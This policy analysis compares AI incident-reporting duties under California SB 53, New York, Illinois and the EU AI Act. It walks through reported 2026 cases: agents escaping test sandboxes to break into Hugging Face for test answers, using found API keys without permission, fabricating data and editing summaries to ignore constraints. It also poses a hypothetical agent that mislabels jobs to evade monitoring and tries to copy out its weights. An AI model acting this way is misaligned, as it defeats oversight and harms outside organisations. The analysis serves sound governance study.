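Frontier developers of any size must report incidents, but Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) shows that only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so. SB 53 exempts false statements made in good faith but not good-faith failures to report, so a large developer that honestly misjudged an incident could still face a penalty, although the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

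The states let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own if the state has designated that rule and it is at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text from before final passage.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
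| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice (in force) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Signatories: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm; others: "without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Seven items at first; root cause and related patterns by the final report | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
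| EU Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | National authority | Commission's separate template, published in draft | As above | Set by member states |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Cal OES; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Date; why the event qualifies; short description; whether it involved internal use | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
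| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; otherwise as in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in New York | Emergency-management agency and attorney general; otherwise as in California | As in California | As in California | As in New York |

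The required detail differs as much as the deadlines do. The American laws require a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and a developer may amend its report later but need not. An EU signatory must explain the chain of events and eventually the root cause. Cal OES could therefore learn that a model had deceived its developer without learning which safeguard had failed. A regulator would need to know which one failed to tell whether other companies rely on the same safeguard.

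### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53's definitions, in the text on Counsel Stack, a database of American law, cover four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
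- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definition excludes some serious events, because deception is the only kind of incident that can qualify without anyone being harmed. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. A signatory to the EU Code would have five days to report it, because the Code counts the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

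The catastrophic-harm category uses the same threshold as catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. Suppose a terrorist used a model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon that killed 40 people. On the most natural reading, the developer would not have to report the attack, because the deaths fall short of the threshold, nobody stole the weights, and the model was under its user's control and did not deceive its developer. In the EU, the developer would have to report the same attack within ten days. A suicide that a chatbot had encouraged could also be reportable in the EU, if the company had reason to suspect a link, but it would not fit any of the American categories.

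An incident falls into the deception category only if the model deceives its developer. Lying to a customer or openly breaking a rule is not enough. The category excludes deception during tests, but only tests designed to elicit it. If a model hid its actions from its developer during an ordinary hacking test, the incident might still qualify, although the company could argue that the test was partly meant to see whether the model would cheat.

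The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to apply. The law does not specify a baseline for the increase or a method for measuring it. The developer makes the first judgment and has an interest in concluding that the risk was small.

### A near miss under both definitions

Imagine an unreleased model is working overnight as a coding agent for its developer's staff. The company's monitoring software pauses any job that uses too much computing power. To finish faster, the agent labels its jobs as routine maintenance so the software ignores them, then starts copying its own weights to a rented server outside the company. A network filter blocks the transfer. An engineer finds the false labels the next morning. No one is hurt, and nothing has left the company.

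| Element | In this case | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| US: access to or theft of weights, causing death or injury | The agent tried to copy the weights; no injury | No |
| US: harm from a catastrophic risk | No harm | No |
| US: loss of control, causing death or injury | The company arguably lost control for a night; no injury | No |
| US: the model used deceptive techniques | It gave its jobs false labels | Yes |
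| US: against its developer, to subvert controls or monitoring | The labels fooled the company's own monitoring software | Yes |
| US: outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The agent was doing ordinary work | Yes |
| US: demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The model tried to escape control, but the filter stopped it | Disputable |
| EU: leads directly or indirectly to a listed harm | No harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | No |
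| EU: serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code | The weights never left the company | Probably not |

Under the American law, whether the company must report the event depends on what the model's behaviour demonstrates about catastrophic risk. The better reading is that the event qualifies. Evading a developer's control is one of the three routes to catastrophe that the law names, and this model tried to do so while hiding from its monitor. A single filter stopped it, but that does not change how the model behaved. The law's wording is loose enough, though, that a developer could decide in good faith not to report, on the grounds that its safeguards worked and that a mislabelled job is a long way from killing 50 people.

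If the filter had failed and the copy had reached the rented server, an EU signatory would probably have five days to report it. The Code's duties apply throughout a model's life, so they would cover this model even though it was unreleased. In the US, a successful transfer would strengthen the case that catastrophic risk had increased, but the weight-theft category still would not apply because no one was injured.

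### Harms with several causes

These definitions are written for one event involving one model, so they are poorly suited to harm that arises when several systems interact. Suppose one company's agent posts a faulty program in a public code library. Another company's agent finds it, installs it on a hospital's computers and shuts down the scheduling system, and a patient is injured because of the delay. From their logs, the first developer could tell only that its agent posted some code, and the second that its agent installed a program from a public source, so each could say that it never lost control of its own model.

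Under these laws, catastrophic risk requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, so a developer cannot escape the duty merely because other software was also at fault. But the harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model". If copies of one agent stole $20 million from each of 100 companies, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but it would count as catastrophic harm only if the thefts were treated as a single incident.

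EU law deals better with indirect causes. Its definition covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", and reports under the Code should cover the whole chain of events. The Code also lets a company group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. However, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* says the duty arises when a model's development or use "causes" a serious incident. A company that sees only its own part of the chain may not realise that its model was a cause. If two companies each saw part of the chain, the AI Office could work out what happened from their reports, but only if both knew enough to file.

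### After a report reaches the authorities

California's confidential portal, hosted by the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, accepts incident reports from both developers and the public, according to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, so an outside researcher who reports an incident has no guarantee that the report will be reviewed.

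The reporting section of California's SB 53 says Cal OES or the attorney general must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before sharing an incident report with other parts of the state or federal government. New York's office may share reports with any government body, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests.

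SB 53 does not require Cal OES to investigate an incident, reply to the company or warn other developers. If one company reported that its agents had found a way around a common type of network filter, Cal OES could pass the report to federal officials, but the section would not require anyone to tell other companies that use the same filter.

Cal OES must produce its first annual report on critical safety incidents for the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2027. The report will contain anonymised, combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a report for every January after that. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, giving more detail about an incident makes it easier to tell which company had it. If the office had reviewed two incidents, it might be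 able to say little more than that there were two and that one involved internal use.

A report of no incidents would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious had happened, that events fell outside the definition, or that companies had failed to report them. Cal OES could not tell which from its own files, because the law doesn't require developers to report the events they considered and ruled out.

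New York's first annual report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. Both reports must include any changes to the law that the office recommends, so legislators will get the office's view of whether the definition works, in addition to a count. SB 53 does not require such recommendations in the Cal OES report.

### OpenAI's voluntary reports

OpenAI set up its own reporting system on 16 September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains how the company will track, investigate and publish cases in which its models misbehave. OpenAI released six reports on such cases with it. Before then, the company had often waited to publish several findings in one report, or had put them in a new model's system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

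Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
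| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex; may require a wider safety review or notice to third parties | None |

The first two targets are roughly eight and sixteen calendar days, and the second is close to California's legal deadline. But the track for the most complex cases has no target, and OpenAI said that its break-in at Hugging Face would have gone on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The laws, by contrast, set the shortest deadlines for the most urgent dangers. Because complicated investigations take time, OpenAI could publish a brief first notice and add to it later, as EU signatories must do in their reports to the AI Office.

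The six published cases show why such reports are useful. In one, an unreleased model edited the summaries it relied on to continue its work, telling itself to ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of summary editing. In another, a user asked for a company's earnings figures, and the model searched for exposed API keys (passwords that let software use a service) and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. In two other cases, agents shared information, once through a software repository and once through a public file-hosting site, even though the second task allowed only local files.

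According to press accounts, none of these cases injured anyone, so most of the American definition would not apply. A regulator could still learn from them that agents look for outside channels when their instructions confine them to local files, and could ask other developers whether their agents do the same. But the regulator could not tell from them how common the behaviour is. OpenAI warned against using the cases to judge that, and 27 edited summaries could be a large or a tiny share of the total.

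OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A repeat of known behaviour is useful to a regulator looking for a common weakness, because it is evidence that the earlier fix did not work. The company called its six reports an initial set rather than a full account of known cases. One dated from October 2025, about eleven months before publication.

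No law requires the framework, so OpenAI can change or drop it. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to what OpenAI publishes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separately covers critical safety incidents and reporting to outside bodies, so a case that qualifies under state law must still be reported to the state, whatever track it is on.

### Sharing among developers

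Other developers have disclosed similar incidents without a common timetable. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, all reported cases months after they happened. OpenAI said the industry had no shared standard for what to disclose. OpenAI hoped to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and was working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

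Developers can also warn one another privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models and safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous new capabilities. A company that finds a way past its own safeguards can alert its competitors without waiting for a government office to read a report or deciding whether an injury meets a legal definition.

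The Forum is a better route than the state laws for a quick technical warning, since the people who receive it can fix the problem. But members share voluntarily, and the agreement does not require them to send regulators a copy of what they exchange. If five companies told one another about the same weakness, they could know that a standard safeguard was failing while Cal OES had received no reports.

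## Were the incidents of 2026 reported to regulators?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers accessed websites and computer systems without permission. The European Commission learned of some of these incidents from the companies and of others from the press. California officials decided that the best-known incident fell outside the state's reporting law.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) identify in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* as GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

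The attack began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found no effect on other customers' models or datasets.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI's August technical report says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

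On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). A Commission official later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described their incidents to the Commission before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission therefore probably knew by 21 July.

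### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, to store results, share links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some tried to get around their restrictions or exploit weaknesses in the site. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* reports that four researchers (Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen) counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

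The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the researchers published their findings on Friday 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything.

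### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

Those two dates don't show how long OpenAI had known. If it found the access on 9 September, it told the government within a day, and the problem was its monitoring. If it found the access on 19 June, it took almost 12 weeks to do so, and a legal deadline might have helped.

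Australia would not have learned of the incident through the EU or American reporting duties in either case, because those reports go to authorities in the EU or in the American states. An agent can reach a website in any country, but a government without its own reporting law depends on the developer to volunteer the information or on another government to pass on the report.

### Anthropic's three breaches

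On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test environments should have been isolated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests dated back to April.

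Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of what had happened at Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx reports that the search turned up three incidents. The evidence was already in the company's records, but a reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would not have made Anthropic look for it sooner.

### Meta, Google and Irregular

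Models from Meta and Google were involved in similar cases, as was the testing firm Irregular. Meta's case was public by 3 September, when *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函,聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, listed its Muse Spark among the models that had got into outside systems during evaluations. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, referred to loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission therefore knew of both companies' cases by then, but her remarks don't show whether either company had filed a report.

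An outside firm that helps run a test may see signs of trouble that the developer does not. EU and state laws make the developer responsible for reporting. The developer therefore needs a contract that requires the testing firm to pass on anything suspicious quickly. Otherwise, the developer's reporting deadline may not start until long after the event.

### The dates compared

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | When the public learned | Did a law require a report? |
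|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 9 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Commission: probably by 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | California: no, according to state officials. EU: disputed |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Outside researchers; how OpenAI's leaders learned is unclear | Weeks before 5 September | Commission: by 7 September, on most accounts | 4 September | California: probably not. EU: doubtful |
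| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear; at the latest 10 September if OpenAI gave the notice | Australian government: 10 September | Unclear | California: probably not. EU: unclear |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review of past tests | Before 30 July | Commission: before 30 July | 30 July | California: probably not. EU: disputed |
| Meta and Google: cases involving Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Commission: by 9 October | Meta: by 3 September. Google: by October | California: unclear. EU: disputed if the models were unreleased |

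The "probably not" entries for California assume that no one was injured and that the agents did not deceive their developer.

The delays vary from about a week to four months.

| Case | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Start of the attack to Hugging Face's announcement | 7 |
| Hugging Face | Start of the attack to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 11 |
| Hugging Face | Start of the attack to OpenAI's announcement | 12 |
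| German wiki | First activity to the researchers' publication | 116 |
| German wiki | Last activity to the researchers' publication | 64 |
| German wiki | First activity to the Commission's confirmation that it had a report | 119 |
| Medicare portal | Access to notice | 84 |
| Anthropic | Earliest misconfigured tests, in April, to the announcement | 91 to 120 |

OpenAI took 11 days to discover its role in the Hugging Face case, then probably told the Commission within a day. If the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches ran from that discovery, the company met it easily. Shortening the deadline to one day would have made little difference, but with better monitoring the Commission could have been told up to 11 days sooner.

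OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki incident for weeks, and those weeks were at least part of the delay. A reporting deadline could have shortened that part, but only if the law covered the incident.

The delay was shortest in the one case where the victim, Hugging Face, is known to have raised the alarm. Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion and work out that an AI agent was behind it, whereas a dormant wiki has few visitors who might complain. Four or five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason for regulators not to rely on victims to notice incidents.

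### Whether American law required a report

State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the breach caused none of these. The remaining kind is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena go through its elements one at a time and find each of them uncertain:

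- The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the company. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and early public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide anything.
- The law excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion probably does not apply.
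- The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because an attack with limited costs and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

The catastrophic-risk element may be easier to meet than they suggest. The agents did little damage, but they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both as ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Deception is harder to establish, because an agent can escape from a test environment without lying about it.

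California's conclusion is therefore a reasonable reading of the law. But Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must establish deception and increased risk before it owes a report, when investigators often need the details in a report to establish either. They would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. An unexpected escape from a test environment would then qualify even if no one could yet tell whether the agents had deceived anyone.

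Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener, before signing Wiener's SB 53. Pho reports that Wiener blames the veto and thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

### Whether EU law required a report

The commentary on 虎嗅网 sets out the argument, based on the AI Act's definitions, that there was no duty to report the Hugging Face incident. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released, so on this reading Article 55 did not apply to that model.

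Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, likewise argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The exemption has a practical purpose, because developers need to run dangerous experiments to find out what a model can do, and they might run fewer if every failed experiment counted as a product failure.

A Commission official disagreed. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles between the Commission and the companies. Herbosch (2026) also argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not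 be.

The official's reading fits the purpose of the Act well, since a break-in harms a company just as much when the model responsible is unreleased. It fits the wording less well, because the definitions depend on whether the developer has released the model, and an escape is not a release. The reading may still hold because, as Hardwareluxx notes, the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches another company's live systems arguably takes place in real-world conditions, although OpenAI did not intend it to.

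The Commission may be able to argue more simply that OpenAI had to report the attack because of GPT-5.6 Sol's role in it. Two models took part, and OpenAI described only the other one as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market in July, OpenAI was its provider and had to report serious incidents the model caused. The Act covers indirect causes as well as direct ones, so this duty could apply even if the unreleased model carried out most of the attack.

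The same point could matter for Anthropic's three breaches, which Anadolu Agency attributed to Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. If Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was on sale in the EU when it broke in, the exemption would not cover it.

Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice, whose duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle. The Code cannot extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover, but a company that has promised to follow the Code would find it awkward to argue that its unreleased models are of no concern to regulators.

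The duty to report also applies only to serious incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki episode qualifies. No one died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account identified a breach of fundamental-rights law, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages is hard to describe as serious harm to property. There is a stronger case for calling the Hugging Face incident serious, because the agents broke into a company's live systems.

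The AI Office can still learn indirectly of an event below this threshold. Hennis points out that the Code requires a signatory to reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable, and that near misses can also be grounds for updating a Model Report. The AI Office would then see the incident's effect in a revised document, though probably later and in less detail than in an incident report. The Code also lists public forums among the places a signatory may monitor for signs of misuse. If OpenAI had monitored them closely, it might have found the wiki before the researchers published.

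### What the Commission received

The Commission has confirmed that it received OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face, and its officials said Anthropic briefed them on its three breaches. It is less clear whether the wiki incident was reported.

On 7 September Regnier confirmed that the Commission had an incident report from OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and articles in several other outlets took him to mean a report about the wiki. But on 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

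The evidence that OpenAI sent a report is stronger, because Regnier was answering questions about the wiki and said the Commission was examining the document. But his quoted words do not name the incident, so a misunderstanding is possible. He also declined to say when the report arrived. If OpenAI sent it in July, the Commission knew about the wiki well before the public did. If OpenAI sent it on 5 September, the Commission may have learned of the incident from the researchers' website.

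Two inferences about OpenAI also depend on whether it filed a report on the wiki. Hennis thinks the company may have reported more than the law required, having just admitted that its disclosure practices needed to improve. Euractiv infers that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty narrowly and reports only its most serious incidents.

In another case, independent researchers wrote in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI's account is right, it probably had nothing to report, but the AI Office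 had no incident report from which to judge that.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), citing Constantin, reported that by October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because the documents they had handed over voluntarily were insufficient. On 6 November, the AI Office sent the two companies more questions. Virkkunen said that they had filed incident reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them.

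By then, 120 days had passed since the attack on Hugging Face began. The Commission had learned about individual events from the reports, but it still could not tell whether those events were most of the incidents or a small fraction. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

### A study of 480 incidents

These cases involve a few companies over a few months. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz studied a larger sample in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026). They searched the AI Incident Database for signs that organisations had met their duties after something went wrong. They started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020–2026, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with their question. That left 480 incidents involving many kinds of AI, not only frontier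 models.

The researchers chose nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each incident, a program searched the reports for relevant keywords and combined the results with information such as how the problem came to light. It then classified the organisation as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, or labelled the evidence insufficient.

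| What the researchers looked for | Source of the provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | EU AI Act, Article 72 | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A report of a serious incident | EU AI Act, Article 73 | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied it |
| Continuous monitoring of risks | NIST framework | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or shutdown | NIST framework | Evidence in 57.5%, mostly after harm had occurred |
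| Data-protection duties | GDPR | Too little evidence in 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which it applied |

The figures for the AI Act do not measure lawbreaking, because all of the incidents predate any duty to report under Article 73 and many happened outside the EU. Articles 72 and 73 also apply only to high-risk systems, while the frontier cases concern Article 55.

News articles are also a poor source for finding confidential filings. A Commission spokesman confirmed OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face at a press conference. If the notification had stayed confidential, a keyword search might have missed it, and the program could have classed the incident as non-compliant. The 82.9% figure is better evidence that the public can see little of what companies report than that companies rarely report.

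The study's main result is that organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. The study classified about 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partially compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may lead to better compliance, although they acknowledge that well-run organisations may simply do more of both. However, the program used how an incident was discovered as evidence of whether the organisation monitored its system, so an internally detected incident was likely to count as compliant by definition. Much of the seventeenfold difference could come from this overlap.

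The 5% figure doesn't have that problem, but it probably understates how often companies detect problems themselves, because they can find and fix problems that never reach the news. Anthropic's three breaches would not have appeared in any public database if the company had not announced them.

### Incidents that nobody found

These cases became known because a victim noticed an intrusion, researchers came across public traces, or a company searched its old records and published what it found. They don't include incidents where the agent left no public trace and its developer never checked the logs. Without knowing how many incidents happened, no one can calculate the share that companies reported.

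The missing incidents also make the measured delays too short. Suppose ten incidents happened in June 2026, and by November investigators had found five of them, after an average of 60 days. The other five had gone undetected for more than 120 days. Even if investigators found all five on 1 December, the average for the ten would rise to well over 90 days. A regulator that relied on the November figure would think incidents were being found faster than they were.

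The cases also don't show which developer is the safest. OpenAI accounts for three of the five, but outside researchers were looking closely at traces of its agents. Anthropic reported its breaches after searching 140,000 runs, and a competitor that searched none would have had nothing to report. Anthropic's search also covered only test runs, so it could not have found an agent that misbehaved while writing code for the company's own staff.

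## What do usage figures and market signals reveal?

Incident reports cover only AI use that has visibly gone wrong. To learn about other uses, regulators can consult usage studies, which developers publish voluntarily, and surveys by statistical agencies. Regulators can also watch insurers, investors, customers and litigants, who have money at stake in how the models behave.

### How developers study conversations without reading them

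A developer's servers handle every conversation on its own chatbot, but users expect privacy, and no staff could read millions of chats. Developers therefore use AI models to sort them.

Anthropic's tool, Anthropic Insights (originally called Clio), uses one model to write a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out personal details. As *Clio* (2024) explains, software then groups similar descriptions and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy. The system discards very small groups, and other models summarise the remaining ones and check the summaries for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of the system and found that it can leak private information despite these protections.

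For the first release of its Signals data, OpenAI sampled 100,000 consumer messages a month from accounts with a declared age of at least 18. Software removed personal details, and automated classifiers sorted each message into fixed categories by topic and by whether it concerned work.

OpenAI then added random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, to limit how much any one message can affect the published figures. It set ε, the parameter that controls the strength of the protection, at 2, so adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a very small allowance for failure.

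Both methods find common patterns well but often miss rare ones. This protects users, but the rare conversations are often the ones a safety regulator cares about. If one message in a million asked for help with a serious crime, a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain no such request about 90% of the time. OpenAI's published topics, which include writing, technical help and practical guidance, also have no category for misuse or distress, so a regulator could not have found the company's figures on suicidal conversations in this dataset.

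### What the latest studies found

In March, Anthropic (2026) published a study of 1 million conversations from both its consumer site, Claude.ai, and its API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their products. The sample covered 5 to 12 February. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. Personal use there had risen from 35% to 42% since November, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, partly because of student holidays.

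The API results are more useful to a regulator. Automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share of the traffic in three months. In the trading work, Claude monitored markets and proposed investments. Trading's share of the traffic may still be small, but a financial regulator could respond to the growth by asking how many trading firms rely on the same model, since those firms might all try to sell at once.

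For the June edition of the same series, Anthropic (2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous daily sampling. It also found that when people wrote a blog post or article in Claude's chat products, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single human prompt.

Across all tasks, Anthropic's classifier rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat, on a five-point scale. The gap persisted when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model. A regulator that knew only which model a business used would therefore not know how closely anyone supervised the model.

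Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Those who most often delegated whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their jobs. But only 12% of respondents were women, and around 30% worked in computing or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, so the results are weak evidence about workers in general.

OpenAI studies consumer and organisational use separately. Chatterji, Ong and colleagues (2025) found that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use by July 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the consumer figures to September 2026 but excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex.

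*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their staff. The main sample contained 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, taken six months after each had adopted the product. The researchers linked the messages to job titles and used software to classify the tasks. According to TechInformed, more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing at least once a week. Large shares also used it for legal work and for financial or tax tasks.

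Chatterji and colleagues also measured growth in output tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates. Enterprise customers' output grew roughly sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that were already customers in June 2025.

The study's picture of enterprise use was already out of date when OpenAI released it in August. During the study period, ChatGPT produced the vast majority of enterprise output. OpenAI's companion article, *From assistance to execution* (2026), reports that Codex produced 64% of their combined output by June. Agents write more text per task than chatbots do, so Codex did not necessarily do 64% of the work. Even so, a regulator that relied on the larger study would have thought people were mainly asking a chatbot questions, when much of the activity had moved to agents.

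### Who controls the studies

OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the enterprise study. For the part on public companies, they used a random sample of customers to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information about OpenAI's business. The results may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them against the original messages or use those messages to investigate questions that the company would rather not study.

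In 2026 Anthropic tried a more open arrangement, letting three outside institutions design studies of its usage data. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had published independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. METR's sample included conversations from before and after the release of a new model, so METR could compare behaviour in the two periods.

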